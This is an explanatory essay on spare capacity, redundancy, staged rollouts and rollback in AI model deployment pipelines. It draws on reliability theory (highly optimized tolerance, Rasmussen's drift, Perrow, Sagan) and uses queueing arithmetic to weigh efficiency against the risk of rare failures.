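# Redundancy, staged rollout and fragility in AI deployment pipelines

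## What is slack in an AI deployment pipeline, and what does it cost?

A deployment pipeline is the series of steps that takes a trained AI model, or a change to its software, prompts or settings, from testing to all users, and then keeps it running. Slack is the capacity, duplication, time or reversibility that the pipeline does not need on an ordinary day. Examples include processors kept idle for a rush of requests and a week of testing that finds nothing. Slack takes money or time and usually has no visible benefit, so a developer who wants to serve more users with the same machines always has a reason to cut it. Cutting it does harm on the unusual days when it is needed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced a month of complaints about the company's coding assistant to a lower default setting, a bug in caching code and one instruction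 about the length of answers, none of which changed the model itself.

### From finished training to daily use

When training ends, the developer has a file of weights, the numbers that make up the model. The developer then checks the model in several rounds before full release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. OpenAI first tests a candidate model on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and general chat. Experts then talk to it to catch what the automatic scores miss. OpenAI also runs safety evaluations, which can block a launch. These mostly test for direct harm by a malicious user, and for the most capable models OpenAI also checks whether a release could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the candidate to a small number of users and looks at their ratings,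 their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they use it.

An organisation that runs somebody else's model on its own machines needs a different set of checks. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) divides deployment into five stages. In small-scale testing, the team runs the model on a few GPUs (the processors that run most AI models) and checks whether it works with the surrounding software. In workload capture, the team records real sessions to learn what the platform must serve. In sizing, it replays those recordings at rising load until throughput stops growing. In pre-production, it compares the whole candidate system with the previous version and with outside results. It continues the comparison in production because no recording fully matches live traffic.

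When the team rolled out four large models, the platform's throughput on captured workloads was about 60 percent of its throughput on public recordings. A team that skipped the captured workloads and sized its platform on the public recordings alone would have expected roughly 1.7 times the actual throughput.

After the tests, a change commonly goes to the company's own staff, then to a canary (a small group of users or machines that gets the change before the rest), and then to everyone. In daily service, software spreads requests over many copies of the model, and engineers watch error rates, delays and complaints.

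### Changes that leave the model alone

The deployment pipeline carries more than the model's weights. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes a serving system at Microsoft in which one layer holds the model's settings, the rules for routing requests, the policy for balancing load and the parameters of the inference engine (the program that runs the model). Engineers can change any of these without retraining the model.

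Prompts are the easiest part of the pipeline to change. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), well-meant additions to a prompt moved three measures in different directions: whether the output was strictly valid JSON (a format that other programs read), whether answers kept to the supplied documents and cited them, and whether they followed instructions. A default setting, such as reasoning effort, can matter as much. Reasoning effort controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. Anthropic writes that longer thinking generally gives better output but takes more time and computing.

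Serving code is a less obvious case. Two programs that run the same weights can give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and the sum of many rounded numbers depends on the order of addition. A model scores every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and, in the simplest mode, emits the one with the highest score. Switching programs shifts all the scores a little. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) call the top token's lead over the runner-up the margin. They prove that the top token stays the same as long as the largest shift minus the smallest is less than the margin, so the output can change only where the top two tokens are nearly tied.

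Their experiment supports this. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, on 500 questions and compared the first token of each answer with that of a high-precision reference. Running the model in BF16, a common lower-precision number format, changed the token on 1.2 to 1.8 percent of questions in the three standard configurations. Simulated eight-bit weights, which save memory, changed it on 4.4 percent. Moving from one request at a time to batches of 50, with everything else fixed, changed it on 1.0 percent, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the service is. In the standard 16-bit configurations, every change occurred among the 39 questions with the smallest margins. The study covers only one small model, short questions and a single token, and a different first token doesn't necessarily lead to a worse answer. Still, routing rules can affect quality, because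 the answer can depend on which machine handles the request when machines run different engines or number formats.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), where SDLC means software development life cycle, recommends restoring the entire configuration of code, data processing and model after a fault, because an old model may not work properly with newer code or data processing. A business that builds on a hosted model can also find its product behaving differently when it has changed nothing, because providers sometimes update their services without changing the version name, as Chishti (2026) points out in *Test Before You Deploy*.

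### Four kinds of slack

Spare capacity is computing power beyond what the present load needs. One cloud platform by default adds GPUs whenever their utilisation (the share of available capacity in use) rises above 60 percent. *MOLT* (2026), a paper on sharing GPU memory, cites that figure and also compares peak load with mean load over a week. The peak was 4.1 times the mean in one public record of requests, and 1.7 and 3.0 times the mean in Microsoft's conversation and coding services. A developer who bought enough machines for the peak and left them all running would use, on average, at most 24, 59 and 33 percent of them, respectively. Autoscaling, which starts and stops machines as load changes, reduces this waste. But a new copy of a large model takes minutes to start, so some of the copies needed for a peak have to be running before it arrives.

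Slack leaves processors idle. *ROSE* (2026), which proposes lending idle serving GPUs to training, replayed a day of real traffic on eight GPUs with a small model, and average compute utilisation was 18.9 percent. The daily swing in traffic explains only part of that. *ROSE* puts the peak minute of such traffic at 1.7 times the daily average, and keeping enough capacity for that peak alone would still allow about 59 percent utilisation. Load also jumps within seconds. *Valve* (2026) reports that production GPUs often switch between idle and fully busy, and that the memory that holds ongoing conversations can fill suddenly when many requests arrive together. Services with many rarely used models waste still more. *C2CServe* (2026) analyses a three-week record of 89 models at Alibaba, in which the median active model was idle for 96 percent of hours. The same record also gives a good reason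 to run with less slack, because one model's peak often fell in another's quiet period, and models that share machines need less spare capacity in total than models that each keep their own.

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job, such as a second region that can answer requests when the first fails. In one example from Ranganathan and colleagues, moving traffic to another endpoint, or service address, raised the share of successful requests and shortened the disruption. Redundancy requires engineering work as well as extra machines. Engineers have to build health checks that detect a failing copy, write rules for moving traffic, keep both copies up to date and practise the switch. At Microsoft the switch was only partly automatic. The switch also requires spare capacity, and the number of GPUs held in reserve limited how much work could be moved away from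 broken machines.

Time is slack when a team spends longer waiting or testing than an ordinary change would need. The plainest example is a soak period, a fixed wait at one stage of a rollout that gives slow or rare faults time to appear. Testing AI agents can itself be slow because they carry out long tasks by themselves. Gretz and colleagues cite a benchmark that allows three hours per task, and 21 percent of the tasks that agents solved took more than two hours. This slack makes users wait longer for both better models and repairs. If a security patch sits through a three-day soak, the vulnerability stays open for three more days, so extra waiting does not always lower risk.

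Reversibility is the ability to return to a previous version, for instance because it is still loaded and ready to run. In a blue/green deployment, a developer keeps two complete copies of the system, one live and one on standby, and returns to the old version by redirecting traffic. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its guide to running reliable services, says this requires twice the resources of a conventional deployment. Storing only the old model's weights costs less, but going back takes longer because engineers must first load the weights onto GPUs and start an inference engine. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a low-cost step, whereas the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in line with their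 number. Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones, so keeping an old version on standby can leave less spare capacity for the current one.

### Outage, silent degradation, harm

Slack protects against failures that differ in kind, and one number cannot describe them all. An outage is the simplest: requests fail, or get no answer in time. Engineers express it as availability, the share of time or of requests for which the service works. The permitted downtime is one minus the availability, multiplied by the length of the period, and Google's *Availability Table* gives these results:

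| Availability | Downtime per year | Downtime per month |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.65 days | 7.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 43.2 minutes |
| 99.99% | 52.6 minutes | 4.32 minutes |

An availability percentage doesn't distinguish partial failures from complete outages. A service that loses one request in a hundred all year and a service that stops completely for 3.65 days can both have 99 percent availability. For services that often fail partially, Google prefers to count failed operations.

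Silent degradation is a fall in the quality of a model's answers while the service appears to be working. Every request succeeds with normal delay, but the code contains more bugs or the advice is worse. The decline may not show up in average scores either if it affects only a small part of the traffic, as it did with the nearly tied tokens.

The remaining outcome is harmful behaviour or misuse, in which a model does damage by its own actions or gives a person real help in doing damage. A reliable service can make this outcome worse because it is also reliable for attackers. Reversibility also helps less here, since taking a model offline ends an episode of bad answers but cannot recall instructions that someone has already copied. A developer may even choose an outage to stop harm, which is one reason to assess the outcomes separately when deciding whether slack is worthwhile.

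### The steps of a staged rollout

A staged rollout releases a change to a growing share of users or machines, with a check before each increase. GitLab's public *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* describes this process for an assistant that completes programmers' code. Each new model sits behind a feature flag, a switch that controls who receives it.

The fullest version of the procedure starts with shadow testing, before any user sees the change. The system copies live requests to the candidate, records its answers and then discards them, while users get answers from the old version. This tests the candidate under real prompts and load without risk to users, but the copied requests need additional GPUs. Google warns that the two systems can also interfere with each other. For example, if they share a cache (a store of recent results), the candidate may look faster than it is because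 it can reuse results the old version has stored. GitLab's guide has no shadow step and starts by giving the change to people.

GitLab's first rollout group is the team that builds AI coding features, along with other interested colleagues, who know the current models well enough to notice a difference in speed or correctness. This step is optional, but the next one, release to all GitLab staff, is compulsory. The larger volume of requests shows whether the company must raise its quota with the model's provider or correct the model's output before users see it. Both groups act as canaries, although programmers at a software company are hardly typical customers. Google uses the term more strictly, to mean a release that engineers compare with a control, the part of the service that still runs the old version. If a faulty release fails 20 percent of requests and the canary receives 5 percent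 of traffic, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. That protects users, but it also makes the fault easy to miss in the overall rate, so engineers must measure the canary separately. A small canary is also less likely to reveal rare faults, because it handles fewer requests.

GitLab then lets selected customers opt out if they cannot switch in time, and releases the model to everyone else. The guide recommends a percentage-based rollout but permits a release to all users at once. With a gradual rollout, a team can check different things at each stage. Google advises looking for crashes and failed requests while the canary is small, and leaving measures that need more traffic for the larger stages. *Statement 36* of the Australian government's AI standard adds that moving traffic in steps keeps a newly started system from being overwhelmed.

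A rollout should include a soak period, a wait to monitor the new version, between increases in traffic. GitLab's guide doesn't set one. For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends sending 5 to 10 percent of traffic to the new version and monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours. The wait should include busy hours, because slowdowns tend to appear only under heavy load. Teams that release many times a day cannot wait this long for every change.

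If a check fails, the team rolls back to the previous version. *Statement 36* recommends automatic rollback for critical failures that the agency has defined in advance, and a human decision for the rest. With a feature flag, rolling back can mean just changing a setting, but only if the developer has paid to keep the old model running. When OpenAI returned ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025, the full rollback took around 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable while it moved the traffic.

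## Why might a more efficient system suffer worse rare failures?

A team with a fixed amount of protection gets the lowest average loss by using most of it against frequent failures. Rare failures get less protection, so they do more damage. Carlson and Doyle turned this trade-off into a theory in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* at the end of the 1990s. Their term describes systems that design or evolution has tuned for high output despite known hazards. Such systems cope very well with the hazards they are tuned for but are unusually sensitive to design flaws and unexpected events.

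### A forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle's example is a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each site holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one site. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is the share of sites that still hold a tree afterwards. If a forester plants at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until most of them form one connected cluster, then falls because a single spark can burn most of the forest.

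A planned forest can be much denser. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, each at the site that most raised the expected yield, and reached yields above 0.9. The empty sites formed firebreaks around compact patches of trees. Patches were small where sparks landed often and large where they seldom landed, so most fires were small and a few were very large. Fire sizes followed a power law, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size. Huge fires are far more common under a power law than under a bell curve.

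The planned forest held more trees than the randomly planted one, yet its fires were smaller on average. But it had new weaknesses. One extra tree in a firebreak let a fire cross into the next patch. If the forest was planned for an uneven pattern of sparks and they began to land evenly, large fires became more frequent than small ones. In a deployment pipeline, a firebreak corresponds to anything that limits the blast radius, the share of users or systems that one fault can reach.

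### How to divide a fixed amount of protection

The same idea takes only a few lines of algebra in a simpler model by Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*. Suppose that failure i happens with probability pᵢ in a given period and causes a loss lᵢ. The team gives it rᵢ units of protection, and more protection means a smaller loss:

lᵢ = rᵢ^(−b)

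The positive number b measures how quickly protection reduces the loss. If b is 1, doubling the protection halves the loss. The total protection is fixed, and the team wants to minimise the expected loss, which is the sum of pᵢ × lᵢ over all failures.

At the best allocation, a little more protection must prevent the same expected loss wherever the team puts it. Otherwise the team could move some protection from one failure to another and do better. For failure i, a small extra unit of protection prevents an expected loss of b × pᵢ × rᵢ^(−b−1). Setting this equal to the same constant for every failure and solving for rᵢ gives two results, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

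rᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+b))

lᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(−b/(1+b))

When b is 1, protection is proportional to the square root of the probability. An event 100 times rarer gets a tenth of the protection and does ten times the damage. By the team's own measure this is the right choice, because the rarer event still adds only a tenth as much to the expected loss. Doyle and Carlson use a b of 2 for forests, where firebreaks are lines that divide an area. An event 100 times rarer then gets 22 percent of the protection and does about 22 times the damage. (Their loss formula also subtracts a constant, so the simple version above matches it only for large losses.)

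In an invented example, a service has a common fault with a 50 percent chance of occurring each year and a rare fault with a 0.5 percent chance. The team has 11 units of protection, and a fault assigned r of them causes 100/r hours of disruption.

| | Lowest expected loss | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against the common fault | 10 units | 5.5 units |
| Protection against the rare fault | 1 unit | 5.5 units |
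| Hours lost when the common fault occurs | 10 | 18.2 |
| Hours lost when the rare fault occurs | 100 | 18.2 |
| Expected hours lost per year | 5.5 | 9.2 |

The optimised plan cuts the expected loss by 40 percent but makes the rare fault 5.5 times as damaging. That fault occurs about once in 200 years. In years without it, the optimised plan never loses more hours than equal shares would, and it loses fewer whenever the common fault occurs.

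Cutting the total amount of protection is a separate kind of saving. If the team halved its 11 units and divided the rest in the best way, the loss from the common fault would double from 10 hours to 20, and the loss from the rare fault would double from 100 to 200. The team would soon notice the increase from the common fault, but it might never see the increase from the rare one.

### How far the model applies to a real pipeline

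Doyle and Carlson compared their results with 4,284 fires on United States Fish and Wildlife Service land and about 130,000 web file transfers at Boston University. The match was close, although they acknowledge that nobody had optimised either the forests or the websites as a whole. The original forest grid fits real fires less well. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) solved it exactly in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* and found that, as fires get larger, they should become rare much faster than they do in real forests. *Re-inventing Willis* also objects that Carlson and Doyle get a power law out of their model only because they put other power laws in.

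These are good reasons to distrust the exact exponents, but the basic result holds under much weaker assumptions. If all failures share one loss curve, and each extra unit of protection helps less than the one before, the plan with the lowest expected loss always gives rarer failures less protection. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) separately gives some mathematical support to the idea of a trade-off. It shows that networks with linear dynamics cannot maximize both efficiency and robustness to changes in their connections.

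A more practical problem is that the team must know the probabilities. Doyle and Carlson warn that wrong estimates can have disastrous effects, particularly for small probabilities, because those failures have the least protection. In the invented example, if the rare fault is ten times as likely as the team believes, both plans lose an average of 10 hours a year, so optimising has no benefit. If the fault is 20 times as likely, the optimised plan loses 15 hours and equal shares lose 10.9. A team can easily make an error of that size when estimating the probability of a kind of failure that no AI service has yet had.

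The model also gives each failure its own separate protection, as a firebreak in one corner of a forest does nothing for the opposite corner. But much of the slack in a pipeline protects against many failures at once. A standby copy of the old version limits the damage from a bad prompt, a caching bug, or a fault that nobody has thought of. Money that a team spends on common failures therefore also protects against rare ones, and the trade-off is weaker than the algebra suggests. In the other direction, the model assumes that failures are independent and that protection doesn't change their probability. In practice, one event can cause several failures together, and a safeguard can itself break something.

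Finally, the team in the model cares only about the average. Newman and colleagues instead made their forester dislike large losses, so that one big fire counted as worse than several small ones with the same total area. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with a moderate dislike of large losses and to 0.888 with a strong one. Large fires became much rarer, and fires that burned the whole forest disappeared. They note that the average yield could fall further in other models, including the resource model above.

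If the team in the invented example minimises the expected square of the hours lost, it gives about 9 units to the common fault and 2 to the rare one. The rare fault then causes a loss of 51 hours instead of 100, while the expected loss rises by only 5 percent, to 5.8 hours. A developer can therefore keep most of the benefit of optimising and avoid much of the worst damage, provided that somebody has already listed the rare fault.

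### What uneventful years can prove

Cutting slack lowers the next computing bill, but the extra risk may not become visible for decades, and a long period without a serious failure is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that a serious failure has the same probability p every year, independently of other years. The chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)^10, which falls below 5 percent only when p is above 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. Ten years without a failure are therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a yearly probability as high as about 26 percent. After only four such years, the limit is 53 percent. A team would need about 300 years without a failure to bring it below 1 percent.

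A team that cuts slack will probably get results that seem to justify the cut. If the probability of a serious failure is 2 percent a year, the chance of a decade without one is 82 percent. If the cut doubles the yearly probability to 4 percent, that chance is still 66 percent. Most teams that doubled their risk this way would see no serious failure for ten years, and could reasonably tell their managers that the slack had been a waste.

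The same arithmetic doesn't prove that the margin was worth its cost. The 26 percent is an upper limit, and a decade without a failure is even more likely if the probability is close to zero. A team that defends every reserve by pointing to disasters that haven't happened has no more evidence than a team that wants to cut reserves. Combining records from many services adds years of data, but those years provide less evidence than their number suggests if the services share a supplier or software. Old records also become less informative when a system changes, and AI developers change their systems often.

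The evidence is much better for safeguards that are used at every release. If a soak period has found nothing in 50 similar releases, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 6 percent on the share of releases with a fault that the soak would catch. A team can weigh that figure against the delay, but it can't do this for a safeguard that it expects to need once in 50 years.

### Drift under cost pressure

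Carlson and Doyle's forester chooses a plan once, but organisations cut their margins gradually, often without anyone deciding how much risk to accept. The standard account is by Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes daily work as movement within three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the first fails financially, one that crosses the second gives its staff more work than they can accept, and one that crosses the third is no longer operating safely.

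Rasmussen compares the small variations people constantly try in their work to the random movements of molecules in a gas. Management tries to avoid financial failure and staff try to avoid excessive effort, and both pressures move the organisation towards the limit of safe operation. It gets closer through many small improvements, each of which makes sense to the person who makes it.

Several layers of protection can make a system's drift toward failure harder to see, because when a team weakens one layer, the others still work and nothing happens. Suppose one team at an AI developer shortens the soak period because it can roll back quickly. Another team removes the standby copy of the old model because the soak period has caught every recent fault, and a third lends the reserve GPUs to researchers because the service hasn't needed them for months. Each team is relying on safeguards that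 other teams are reducing. Rasmussen concludes that layered defences tend to decay over time when cost pressure dominates.

Rasmussen's main example is the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. The shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, passenger numbers were too high, and managers had moved the ship to a port with a different type of berth while keeping crews under time pressure. Separate departments made these decisions, and none of them could see the whole situation. Rasmussen argues that if the crew had avoided the mistake that set off the accident, something else would probably have caused it later. He finds the same pattern in court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl.

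A weakness of this evidence is that courts investigate organisations that had accidents, while nobody writes a report on a company that trimmed its margins for 20 years without one. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the account is coherent but not how common drift is. Brooker (2014), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, nevertheless applies Rasmussen's model to large computer services in *The Operations Gradient* and asks whether listening more to operators could make complex systems safer.

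Rasmussen expects people to use up a wider margin by working faster or more cheaply, and cites radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. A safety campaign helps only while its pressure continues. He prefers to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it, rather than simply adding margin. He thinks operating close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin that erodes unpredictably. This supports developers that want high utilisation, because load tests that find a service's breaking point may do more for safety than a large reserve of unknown size.

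### When safeguards add to the danger

Some researchers argue that safeguards can cause accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow classifies systems by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means a problem spreads before anyone can stop it. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Any buffers have to be part of the original design. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step or use a substitute that happens to be available.

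Perrow concludes that systems with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, which is why he calls them normal. Extra alarms and backups don't solve the problem, because they add more parts that can interact. He points to Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

One AI pipeline can have both loosely and tightly coupled steps. Before release, coupling is loose, since a team that sees a strange test result can wait a week. Once a model is live, coupling is tight, because software moves requests, starts new copies and retries failures within seconds. A faulty health check in that software can take working machines out of service and push their load onto the rest, in which case the system would have been safer without the check.

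Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applies this kind of reasoning to guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, warned that more guards could produce less security, for three reasons:

- Extra components can create a common-mode error, a fault that disables all of them together. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes his warning that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact".
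- People may shirk. Each guard makes less effort because others are on duty.
- An organisation may overcompensate. It feels safer and takes larger risks.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) illustrates Sagan's argument with the hydraulic lines of the DC-10 airliner. The plane had three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps, power and fluid, and the industry considered a triple failure impossible. In 1989 debris from a broken engine disabled all three.

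Redundancy also hides faults. If a backup takes over smoothly, users notice nothing and engineers have less reason to repair the original. If the backup is broken, nobody finds out while the original works. Both situations fit Rasmussen's point that damage to one of several defences has no immediate effect. A leaner system shows its faults sooner, which helps when the faults are small and the team can fix them quickly.

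The strength of these effects is a separate question. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's calculation for shirking. In Sagan's calculation, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn kept the 75 percent starting point but had each extra guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 in one version and 0.95 in another. The table shows the results under all three rules, assuming that guards succeed or fail independently and that one success is enough.

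| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Depending on the rule, a fourth guard makes the site less safe, slightly safer or almost perfectly safe. Bunn points out that nobody has published data on how strong shirking is. He adds that guards can also become more effective as their numbers grow, because those who expect to win are less likely to run away. A larger force can also require two people for every critical task, so that one traitor cannot act alone.

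Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with all three of Sagan's effects. Common-mode errors could make extra guards harmful. Shirking made those errors worse and wasted effort. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. Like Bunn's curves, the simulation depends on assumptions about how people behave. It supports Sagan's warning that redundancy can do harm, but is not evidence that it usually does.

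### The high-reliability reply

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, took a different approach from Perrow. They studied air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, looking for organisations that ran dangerous and complex operations with very few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. People in them treat small faults as warnings, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to what is happening at the front line. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. They also prepare to recover from failures they did not prevent.

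If this account is right, complexity does not make disaster inevitable, and redundancy can work well when people maintain it. A second check is valuable if the second person actually does it, and training and practice reduce the shirking and hidden faults that worry Sagan and Rasmussen.

A defender of Perrow can answer that these organisations may have been lucky. An aircraft carrier launches and lands so many planes that its record is good evidence about ordinary flight accidents, but it is very weak evidence about a disaster that might happen once in a century. It is also unclear how well the lessons transfer to AI development. High reliability takes training time and spare staff, so it is hardly an argument for cutting them to gain efficiency. A carrier crew also repeats much the same operation every day, while an AI developer may replace the model and its software several times a year.

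### What the arguments mean for each kind of slack

Spare capacity can help even when the team doesn't know which failure is coming, because the same idle GPUs can absorb a rush of users, replace broken machines or help with a problem nobody predicted. It also loosens the coupling by giving operators time to think, and machines of the same type add little complexity. A separate benefit is that it shortens ordinary queues. Its weakness is the one Rasmussen describes, since an idle processor is an obvious expense and somebody always has a use for it. Lending it to other work is less risky if the service can take it back within seconds and the team regularly tests this.

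Perrow's and Sagan's criticisms apply most strongly to redundancy. A second region needs extra machinery, such as health checks, that can itself fail. Its value also depends on whether one event can disable both regions. Bunn recommends mock attacks to find out how well a guard force of a given size performs, and a developer can similarly test the backup by deliberately moving live traffic to it. A team that never does this may be better off with one simple system that it understands.

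Extra time before a release loosens coupling without adding machinery, so Perrow's theory supports it. Sagan's point about shirking still matters if several people review a change and each relies on the others. Time is also the easiest kind of slack for a team to trim based on evidence, because every release is a new observation. That evidence covers ordinary faults, but teams learn little from it about a dangerous failure that appears in one release in a thousand.

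The ability to roll back protects against faults that nobody anticipated, which are the faults Carlson and Doyle's optimised systems handle badly. It may also encourage a team to test less and release more. That can still be worthwhile if most faults are easy to undo, but not where the harm is irreversible.

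## How much spare computing capacity does an AI service need?

An AI service needs spare capacity to keep queues short during normal operation and to take over the work of machines that fail. A developer can estimate both needs with simple arithmetic. It is harder to allow for the fact that an overloaded service can stay overloaded long after the extra load has gone.

### Why waiting grows as utilisation rises

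In a simple queueing model, one server handles requests one at a time, in the order they arrive. Requests arrive at random, and their processing times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of S seconds, so many are short and a few are long. Utilisation, u, is the arrival rate multiplied by S.

Suppose a new request finds L others in the system on average. Each of them still needs S seconds on average, including the one in progress, because of a special property of the exponential distribution. The new request then needs S seconds itself, so its mean time in the system is T = L × S + S. Little's law, a general result about queues, adds that L equals the arrival rate multiplied by T. That makes L × S equal to u × T, so T = u × T + S, which gives:

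T = S / (1 − u)

| Utilisation | Mean time in the system | Mean time if load rises by 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2S | 2.1S |
| 80% | 5S | 6.3S |
| 90% | 10S | 18S |
| 95% | 20S | 400S |

A developer who moves from 90 to 95 percent utilisation cuts the machine cost of each request by about 5 percent but doubles the mean time. The last column matters more, because it shows that a service at 95 percent has almost no room for a wrong forecast. The figures are long-run averages, so a brief rise in load would end before the queue reached 400S.

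The mathematician John Kingman published a more general formula in 1961. It approximates the mean wait W before processing starts, and it works best when the server is nearly full:

W ≈ u / (1 − u) × (a² + s²) / 2 × S

Here a is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean, and s is the same ratio for processing times. Both equal 1 in the simple model above. Suppose arrivals are random and utilisation is 80 percent. If every request takes exactly five seconds, the mean wait is 10 seconds. If nine requests in ten take one second and the tenth takes 41 seconds, the average processing time is still five seconds, but the mean wait rises to about 68 seconds, and most of the requests waiting take only one second to process. Separating long requests from short ones, or limiting the length of requests, can therefore shorten queues without new machines.

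### Why large pools can run fuller

With many servers, a request waits only if all of them are busy, and random ups and downs in demand partly cancel out. If requests arrive independently and keep R servers busy on average, the number in progress has a standard deviation of about √R. In a fleet of R + 2√R servers, all of them would be busy only a few percent of the time.

| Average number of busy servers | Fleet size | Utilisation |
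|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 100 | 120 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 98% |

This is a strong argument for large providers to run with a thinner margin than small ones, and a reason not to split a fleet into separate pools for each model, region or customer. But the calculation assumes that users act independently. A larger pool gives much less protection against surges in which many users act at once, such as when the working day starts, a rival service fails, or thousands of programs retry at the same moment.

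### Surviving the loss of a site

Suppose a service runs at N equal sites, each with utilisation u. If one site fails, each remaining site must run at a utilisation of u × N / (N − 1), which is possible only if u is below (N − 1) / N. Four sites at 85 percent utilisation could not absorb a failure, because the remaining three would have to run at 113 percent of their capacity.

The limit itself is too high, because queues would keep growing if the surviving machines ran at 100 percent of capacity. The last column below keeps them at 90 percent.

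| Sites | Highest utilisation if the survivors may be full | Highest utilisation if the survivors stay at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 67% | 60% |
| 4 | 75% | 67.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 81% |

These limits apply at the busiest time of day. *ROSE* reports a daily pattern in which the peak minute is 1.7 times the average. With that pattern, four sites that stay at or below 67.5 percent of capacity would average about 40 percent. The developer would be paying for two and a half times the capacity that its average load needs, although it could sell some of the idle time for interruptible work.

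Many developers could reasonably decide not to buy enough spare capacity to cover a site failure. If the four sites stay at 85 percent utilisation and one fails, the service can refuse 12 percent of requests and answer the rest normally. If a site is down for eight busy hours a year, the refused requests amount to about 0.01 percent of the year's total. Lowering utilisation to 75 percent to avoid those refusals would take 13 percent more machines all year round.

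The cheaper plan works only if the service refuses the excess requests. If it accepts them all, a 30-minute site failure creates a backlog that takes another 20 minutes to clear after the site returns, even if no users retry their requests. The overload can also disable more machines. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its reliability guide, describes how one copy of a service fails from overload, which increases the load on the other copies until they fail too. If one of the three surviving sites failed this way, the last two would face 170 percent of their capacity.

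### What is different about language models

A GPU that serves a language model works on many requests at once, so the single-server formula is only a rough guide. The inference engine first reads the whole prompt and produces the first token, a stage called prefill. It then produces the other tokens one at a time, which is called decode. Most engines use continuous batching, which lets new requests join the current batch between steps. A bigger batch produces more tokens per second in total, but each step takes longer, so every user in the batch gets a slower answer.

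In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured this kind of service on one H100 GPU with a seven-billion-parameter model and prompts of about 12,000 tokens. The service's capacity was 2.78 calls per second. At 54 percent of that rate, a typical call returned its first token after 0.31 seconds and its last after 4.5 seconds, so roughly seven calls were in progress at any time.

Delays also grew with volume in production at Microsoft. Ranganathan and colleagues report that the number of tokens their service generated rose by 27 percent between April and June 2025. The median delay before the first token rose only from 0.09 to 0.10 seconds, but the delay that a quarter of requests exceeded rose from 0.21 to 0.27 seconds. They think the engines may have been getting full, but inefficient use of memory or a bottleneck elsewhere could have had the same effect.

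Memory often runs out before computing power does. While a model works on a conversation, the engine stores each token's intermediate results in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Each new token takes more of this memory, and the engine can't free all of it until the answer is finished. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (2026) treats this memory as the service's capacity limit. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) points out that a request can therefore fit when the engine accepts it and still cause an overflow later.

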